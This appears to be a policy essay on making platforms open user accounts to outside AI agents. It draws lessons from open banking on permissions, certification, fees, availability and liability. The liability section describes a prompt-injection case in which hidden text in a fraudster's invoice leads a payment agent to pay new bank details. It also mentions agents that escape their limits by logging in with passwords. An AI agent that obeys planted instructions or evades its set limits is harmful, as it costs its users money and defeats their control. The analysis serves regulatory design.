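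Năsulea and Năsulea see the access itself as the risk, because an assistant that can see the screen, hear the microphone and control apps gives attackers more ways in. They also see a conflict between two EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, calls for giving outsiders as little access as possible, while the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give them as much access as Gemini has.

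The proposed remedy has three tiers. Ordinary app interfaces would be open to every developer. Access to features such as the microphone, screen contents and special AI chips would require an independent security audit. Access to Google's search data, which is a separate dispute, would require privacy safeguards. The proposal cites the EU's open banking law as a precedent, and that law does impose stricter requirements on firms that start payments than on firms that only read accounts.

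The Commission's final decision moved towards their position by allowing certification for five features, but not for live microphone and camera input. The briefing's claim that users would have no say was also too pessimistic, because users choose which assistants may use the features.

The conflict between the two laws seems less severe if platforms divide access by task. Google could treat every assistant equally, including Gemini, and still give each one only the access its current task requires. Năsulea and Năsulea propose a similar approach, in which assistants would request deep access and users could refuse or withdraw it. Equal treatment alone doesn't require platforms to limit access in this way, though.

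### Other people's data

A mailbox contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. A social network account can reveal friends' posts, contacts and group memberships. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is the best-known example of what can go wrong.

About 270,000 people installed the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's interface at the time also let apps collect information about their users' friends, and Facebook estimated in 2018 that the app might have gathered data on up to 87 million people, or more than 300 for each person who installed it. The app's developer broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, but the people whose data it was had no control over the transfer.

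Năsulea and Năsulea argue that mandatory access recreates the conditions behind the scandal: open interfaces, weak control over what developers could request, and no effective way to stop them using data for another purpose. Zhang and Xu also treat social networks as a harder case than shopping. In their simulation of a closed social network, the benefit of giving users an unconditional right almost disappeared.

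No law required Facebook to share the friends' data that reached Cambridge Analytica, so a scandal like that can happen without a mandate. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the collection, and Facebook later removed apps' broad access to friends' information. But narrower permissions could not have stopped the developer from passing on data that the app had legitimately collected. Preventing that requires rules on reuse and a regulator that enforces them.

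Limits that users set for themselves may also not protect the other people in their conversations. A user can still give an agent an entire group chat, and the other members have no say. Moure and colleagues suggest that users should control data that originates from them, but a conversation originates from everyone in it. A mandate for messages and social networks would therefore need some limits that the account holder can't waive. This is much less of a problem for the electricity bill, because the other party is a company and the permission covers only its messages.

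### Rules that age and costs that favour large firms

Agents change from month to month, much faster than laws do. Năsulea and Năsulea note that the Android decision stays in force until another proceeding replaces it, so rights written for the assistants of 2026 will apply to much more capable agents in 2028. Rinehart adds that nobody yet knows which protocol will work best, or whether agents will use several at once. The EU took about 13 years to get from its first open banking law to the one meant to repair it, which gives both objections some support.

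Moure and colleagues reply that protocols can change faster than legislation, so lawmakers can require access and leave the technical detail to standards. Zhang and Xu want regular reviews of the certification standard, with faster changes after a serious incident. The objection seems strongest against certification, because tests of whether an agent is safe can go out of date quickly. It is weaker against permissions, because a maximum payment, an approved payee and an expiry date mean the same thing whichever model runs the agent.

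Compliance costs could also protect the companies that a mandate is meant to challenge. In Zhang and Xu's model, only agent makers with low enough compliance costs choose to certify. They warn that an unnecessarily expensive or opaque standard, or one that a platform controls without outside review, would keep competitors out. They would set much stricter requirements for agents that make payments or send messages than for those that compare products, which would face few.

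A duty limited to the largest platforms spares smaller ones, but in AI it can also leave out a major competitor. Năsulea and Năsulea point out that the Digital Markets Act obliges Google to open its systems but places no matching duty on OpenAI, one of its main competitors. In open banking, licensing didn't keep new firms out, and connecting to thousands of different interfaces was a larger burden. If several platforms offered the same narrow permissions in the same format, small agent makers would probably save money.

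### Where the comparison with banks holds and where it breaks

Large platforms resemble banks in the ways that motivated open banking. Both hold records that customers can't get elsewhere, both may lose business by sharing them, and customers who want outside help will hand over their passwords if they have no better way to give access. The differences between banks and platforms affect which parts of open banking a regulator could copy.

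| | Bank accounts | Email | Documents | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Balances and dated payments | Dated messages with a sender and recipient | Almost anything | Posts, messages and links between people |
| A simple narrow limit | £120 a month to one payee | This month's messages from one company | Files the user picks | Hard to state |
| Typical harm | Lost money | Leaked or forged messages | Leaked or altered files | Exposure of other people |
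| Can a refund fix it? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | No |

Moure and colleagues acknowledge that bank records are more standardised than the data other platforms hold. That is true of documents and social networks, but less so of email, since "messages from the electricity company this month" means the same thing at any mail provider, just as "payments in June" does at any bank. For documents, users can pick the files to share, so the permission need not describe their contents. Access to social networks is harder to limit simply, because permission to read one person's messages also covers what somebody else wrote.

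European open banking also relies on licensed providers that banks can identify. Most agent makers have no equivalent licence, so a mandate for other platforms would have to create a way to recognise trustworthy agents. The AI AGENT Act bill attempts this through registration.

Mail providers would also be harder to supervise than banks. Banks already had regulators who could inspect and punish them, and third-party providers in Europe still complained for years about the banks' poor interfaces. Mail providers have privacy regulators, but few countries have an authority with experience of checking whether a mailbox interface works. But there are far fewer large mail providers to supervise than the thousands of banks in the EU.

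Open banking and email differ most in what can be done after a mistake. A bank can refund an unauthorised payment, but nobody can undo the leak of a medical letter or agree on what the letter was worth. A rule for email could copy open banking's consent records, expiry dates and refusal of requests outside the permission. It could rely less on refunds, so it would have to prevent more of the harm.

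## How could such a rule be written to avoid open banking's failures?

Many of open banking's failures came from questions lawmakers left vague, such as how well an interface had to work or who could act for a customer. Lawmakers could settle most of them in the text of a rule for AI agents. The hardest question is who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment that its permission allowed but its user didn't want, because existing payment rules don't clearly cover that case.

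### Which platforms and accounts

The CMA named nine banking groups, which made it clear who had to comply, but a list of names goes out of date. The US bill's threshold of 50 million American customers wouldn't need updating as companies grow or shrink, though it would probably miss most banks. PSD2 covered banks of every size but only one type of account.

A drafter could instead list the types of account the rule covers and set a size threshold for each. The threshold might be fifty million customers for email and five million for banking. The rule could start with payment accounts, email and files, and add social networks once someone has worked out how to protect the other people in a user's conversations.

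The rule also needs to specify which platforms it covers. If it covered only those that already admit other companies' agents, a platform could escape it by shutting those agents out and keeping its own. The drafter can prevent this by requiring any platform whose own agent can act in users' accounts to let other agents do so on the same terms. The U.S. Senate draft adds a useful safeguard by prohibiting changes to an interface or its terms that have the "purpose, or substantial effect" of unreasonably denying agents access. Including effect matters because a regulator can rarely prove what a platform intended.

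### Who decides which limits users can set

If the law lists the limits that users can set on an agent, users are certain to get them. If it leaves the list to a standards body, experts can work out the detail, but the platforms will probably have seats on that body and may prefer a short list.

The CMA's order left the specifics to a standards body and the UK still got detailed permissions, but that body had secure funding, an independent trustee and nine banks that had to follow the trustee's directions. A drafter who can't count on all three should put a minimum list of permissions in the law.

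*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, suggests limits on amounts, payees, frequency, duration, data sources and geography, along with rules on when the agent must ask the user again. Limits on data, action, amount, recipient, expiry and number of uses seem essential. The standards body would then decide how to express them, such as whether a limit on mail access can combine a sender with a date range. If it missed its deadline, the regulator's default would apply.

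Leaving the format to the market risks producing incompatible standards. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that the standards companies are now developing to verify agents may not work with one another. The review also concluded that consumers must be able to give agents bounded, revocable and verifiable authority.

The UK may soon put one kind of detailed permission into law. The government's July 2026 consultation on payment law proposes a right of access for variable recurring payments, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Depending on how ministers define it, the right could extend these capped payments from transfers between customers' own accounts to bills. Banks and providers have spent years negotiating over that extension.

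The rule should also specify when the user proves their identity. UK and EU law generally requires an identity check on electronic payments, but an agent can't provide a fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, that shows the user has already passed the check. Current rules don't expressly provide for this.

### Three ways to approve agent makers

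| | Financial licence | Registration with a regulator | Certification run with the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PSD2 | AI AGENT Act draft | Android decision |
| What the maker must show | Business plan, security policy, insurance and €50,000 in capital, if it starts payments | Possibly just its own statement that it complies | That its assistant meets privacy, security and integrity standards |
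| Who decides | A national financial regulator | The FTC or a certifier it recognises | Google or a certifier Google approves |
| When access starts | After approval | After registration, with up to 180 days for the evaluation | After a pass, with a decision within four weeks |
| Money to cover losses | Insurance, and capital for payment firms | No requirement in the registration terms | No requirement that the Commission describes |
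| Main weakness | Costly for small makers, and tests the firm more than its AI | A dishonest maker may get in before anyone checks | A competitor writes the test |

A licence shows that a firm is solvent and its managers are reputable, but not whether a hidden instruction can mislead its agent. A certificate may show only whether the agent can be misled. An agent that moves money therefore probably needs both, while one that only reads a few chosen messages could start with registration. Zhang and Xu would also make approval specific to the task, so that permission to compare products doesn't extend to buying them.

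The FCA is already moving towards licences for some agents. In its November guidance, it warned that agents that move money or arrange borrowing may need authorisation, even if their makers call themselves technology providers (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). But the guidance covers only financial services, so an agent that reads someone's mail would need some other form of approval.

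Zhang and Xu compare platforms, governments and independent auditors as certifiers for the technical tests. Platforms know their own systems best but may use safety requirements to keep competitors out. Governments have no such motive but may update their tests too slowly. Zhang and Xu suggest independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents it would be testing, as on Android.

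The rule needs to define certifiers' independence carefully. The US draft excludes any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent maker or platform. A certifier that earned a quarter of its revenue from each of four large agent makers would still qualify, although it could lose that quarter by failing any one of them. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers to applicants, so that makers can't choose a lenient one.

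The standards body needs a supervisor too. *Open Finance Oversight and Supervision* (Dias, Mazer and Jeník, 2026), a paper for the World Bank-based group CGAP, recommends bringing every participant under supervision from the start. It found no country with experience of supervising the bodies that run open finance schemes.

### A fee with a free allowance

Free access gave banks little reason to run a good interface, and negotiated fees favoured the largest banks. The US draft's compromise is free ordinary use, with a fee above a threshold. This would be safer if the fee covered only the running cost of the extra requests, not "risk". The regulator would need to audit those costs, since the costs EU banks reported probably included general computer upgrades.

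The platform would then pay to build the interface itself. If that cost €14.8 million, the average spent by large EU banks, a platform with 50 million customers would pay a one-time cost of about 30 cents per customer.

Suppose a mail platform's audited running cost is 0.05p per request, and each agent maker gets 1,000 free requests per user per month. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes a 30-day month.

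| What the agent does | Requests per month | Requests above the allowance | Monthly fee per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for bills four times a day | 120 | None | None |
| Sorts mail every half hour | 1,440 | 440 | 22p |
| Checks for mail every minute | 43,200 | 42,200 | £21.10 |

The maker of the third agent has a strong reason to check less often. Counting requests by maker also prevents a company from multiplying its allowance by splitting one agent into ten.

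### An availability target that a bad interface would miss

A fixed minimum avoids the weakness of the EU's equal-treatment standard, which requires little of a bank with a poor app. If at least 99.5% of requests had to succeed each month, a platform with steady traffic could fail completely for no more than 216 minutes in a 30-day month.

The mail platform's interface fails twice in June, for 150 minutes and then for 180. Its success rate for the month is 99.24%, which misses the target. If the rule measured performance by quarter, and April and May had no faults, the same platform would score 99.75% and pass. A platform could then have a month like this June in every quarter without breaking the rule.

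The rate also needs to count legitimate requests that the platform wrongly blocks. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems raise an alert when several payment requests arrive in quick succession, and an agent may send requests this way while doing what its user asked.

Availability figures don't count people who give up while connecting an agent, so the rule also needs a target for the share who finish. Suppose 66% of people who start connecting an outside agent finish, compared with 90% of those who start setting up the platform's own agent. If the rule allows a gap of five percentage points, this 24-point gap breaks it, even if the platform's interface never goes down. Where a platform has no agent of its own, the regulator would have to set a minimum completion rate.

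A miss should have quick consequences. Losing the right to charge fees for June would be a fair first step, but it wouldn't trouble a platform that would rather have no outside agents, so penalties should rise with each further miss. Dias and colleagues advise supervisors to correct problems promptly, often by phone, and to keep formal enforcement as a credible threat. They also recommend collecting data frequently from all participants, and planning before launch how to collect it.

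Letting AI agents fall back on the customer's own pages, as PSD2 sometimes allowed third parties to do, would be a bad remedy because the limits the user sets for the agent don't apply there.

### Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong

UK law gives people two main ways to recover money from a bad payment. If they didn't consent to it, the bank must refund them. If a fraudster tricked them into making it, they may qualify for a refund of up to £85,000 under a scheme that began in October 2024, with the sending and receiving payment firms each covering half.

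RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a case that may qualify neither for a refund as an unauthorised payment nor for reimbursement under the fraud scheme. A very small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text giving new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank can argue that the business consented, because customers can consent in advance and this one authorised the agent to settle invoices. The fraud scheme covers fraud by someone who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and its rules don't make clear whether that includes deceiving only software. If the owner had personally fallen for the invoice, the business would probably have got its money back.

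American law has a similar gap. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal protections for credit cards and electronic transfers generally exclude payments by someone the customer authorised to use the card or account. The customer has to pursue that person instead. Credit card law also covers goods that don't arrive as agreed, which would help if an agent ordered a coat that never came, but probably not if it ordered the wrong coat.

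Companies also have a reason to refuse agents when liability is uncertain. Quick and colleagues point out that merchants usually bear the loss on disputed online card payments, so some may block agents. The FCA has told firms to consider what liabilities they could take on by accepting payments that an agent instructs.

Fine-grained permissions would close part of the gap because they record what the customer consented to. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without approving each payment, which makes it hard to say which payments are unauthorised. If the permission also names the payees, a payment to a fraudster's account is clearly outside it. In RUSI's example, the bank should refuse the new account details and would owe a refund if it paid anyway.

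That leaves payments that are within the limits but wrong. Ashfords gives the examples of an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, and one that interprets its instructions differently after a change to the AI model. A drafter could place these losses on any of three parties:

- The customer. This encourages people to set tight limits, but they can't inspect the AI model or see why it made a mistake.
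- The bank. Customers would know where to claim, but the bank has followed the permission correctly. Freshfields warns that payment firms' total exposure could be significant, given how fast agents can pay, and banks would then have more reason to refuse agents.
- The agent's maker. It can test the agent, correct faults and keep records. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

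The agent's maker is the best party to hold liable when the agent acts against the user's instructions or follows someone else's. Ashfords objects that making providers responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic, but detailed limits cap what the maker can owe. With a limit of £120 a month, one user can lose at most £1,440 a year. If one user in 1,000 loses a full month's limit each year, the average cost is 12p per user. If the same agent could empty accounts holding £5,000, losses at the same rate would average £5 per user. An insurer could price the smaller risk much more easily.

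The table assumes a permission to pay up to £120 a month, except in the third row.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss in the UK now | Who would bear it if makers were liable |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen token to pay | The bank | The bank, which could recover the money from a careless maker |
| The agent requests £640 and the bank pays it | The bank | The bank |
| The agent may choose payees and pays a forged invoice | Unclear | The maker |
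| The user says "no more than £90" and the agent pays £110 | The customer, unless the maker's contract helps | The maker |
| The agent pays a genuine £50 bill twice | The customer, unless the payee returns the money | The maker, unless the payee returns the money |
| The user tells the agent to pay the wrong bill | The customer | The customer |

The fourth row shows why the bank's permission and the user's instructions must both be recorded. Ashfords would have providers keep the instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, the steps it took and any warning signs. If a maker couldn't produce these records, the rule could presume it was at fault. The records would reveal a lot about someone's finances, so the rule should also limit who sees them and how long the maker keeps them.

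Ashfords also warns that each company in the chain may call itself a mere technical intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody to claim from. The bank could therefore take every claim and forward those the maker is responsible for, without having to pay them first. Compulsory insurance would cover claims against makers that go out of business. Someone who runs open-source software on their own computer would count as the maker and bear the maker's losses themselves.

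Certifiers and platforms need some liability too. Zhang and Xu suggest holding certifiers liable for grossly negligent reviews, and platforms liable for ignoring valid permissions or arbitrarily excluding approved agents. The rule could set fixed compensation for leaked emails. This would be crude, but users wouldn't have to prove what their privacy was worth.

The UK government asked in its July consultation how consent, authentication and liability should change for payments made by AI agents, according to the law firm Linklaters.

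### Keeping the rule up to date

The EU wrote many of its fixes for open banking into legislation, including the number of failed requests that counts as an outage. The law firm Matheson describes the new texts as more detailed and prescriptive in the areas where PSD2 had problems. Such detailed rules are hard for banks to evade, but changing them may take years. The US instead left the main decisions to an agency, whose new leaders then abandoned the rule.

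The UK's proposal falls between the two. It would move technical requirements from legislation into FCA rules and keep core definitions and consumer protections in statute, according to MLex's *UK payment services and electronic money regime set to be modernized* (2026). For AI agents, the statute could contain the right to set limits, the ban on unjustified refusals, the cap on fees and the rules on who bears losses. The regulator would set the permission format, the size of the free allowance, the service targets and the security tests.

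Zhang and Xu would let a platform suspend an agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time and only if it records its technical reasons. Without a time limit, an emergency suspension could become a permanent ban.

### A specimen duty

The wording below is an illustration, not a proposal from any legislature. The left-hand column reads as one continuous text.

| Specimen wording | Failure it guards against |
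|---|---|
| Where any AI agent, including the platform's own, can act in users' accounts, a covered platform must admit every agent approved for that kind of action, | Platforms reserving account access for their own agents |
| without requiring a contract with its maker. | Banks refusing to sign, or setting terms nobody would accept |
| It must let each user limit the agent's data, actions, amounts, recipients, duration and number of uses, | Access laws that a single on/off permission would satisfy |
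| in the common format that the regulator publishes. | EU providers having to support several specifications |
| It must refuse any request outside those limits, | EU rules that rely on the provider to stay within its consent |
| and must not add limits or steps that the user did not choose, unless it has recorded evidence of a specific risk. | Retyped account numbers, and restrictions to saved payees |
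| An approved agent must not log in with the user's password. | Agents escaping their limits by using the screen |
| Use within the allowance is free, and fees above it must not exceed the audited running cost. | Large banks pricing out competitors |
| Each month, at least 99.5% of valid requests must succeed, | Vague duties, and quarterly averages that hide a bad month |
| and the share of users who finish connecting an outside agent must be within five percentage points of the share for the platform's own. | Customers who give up before any request reaches the interface |
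| The platform must repay losses from requests it carries out beyond the limits. | Platforms that offer limits but don't enforce them |
| The agent's maker must repay losses within the limits if the agent acted against the user's instructions, and must carry insurance for this. | Customers left without a refund because they authorised the agent |
| The regulator must review the format, allowance and targets every year, and may change them without new legislation. | A 13-year wait for the EU's repairs |
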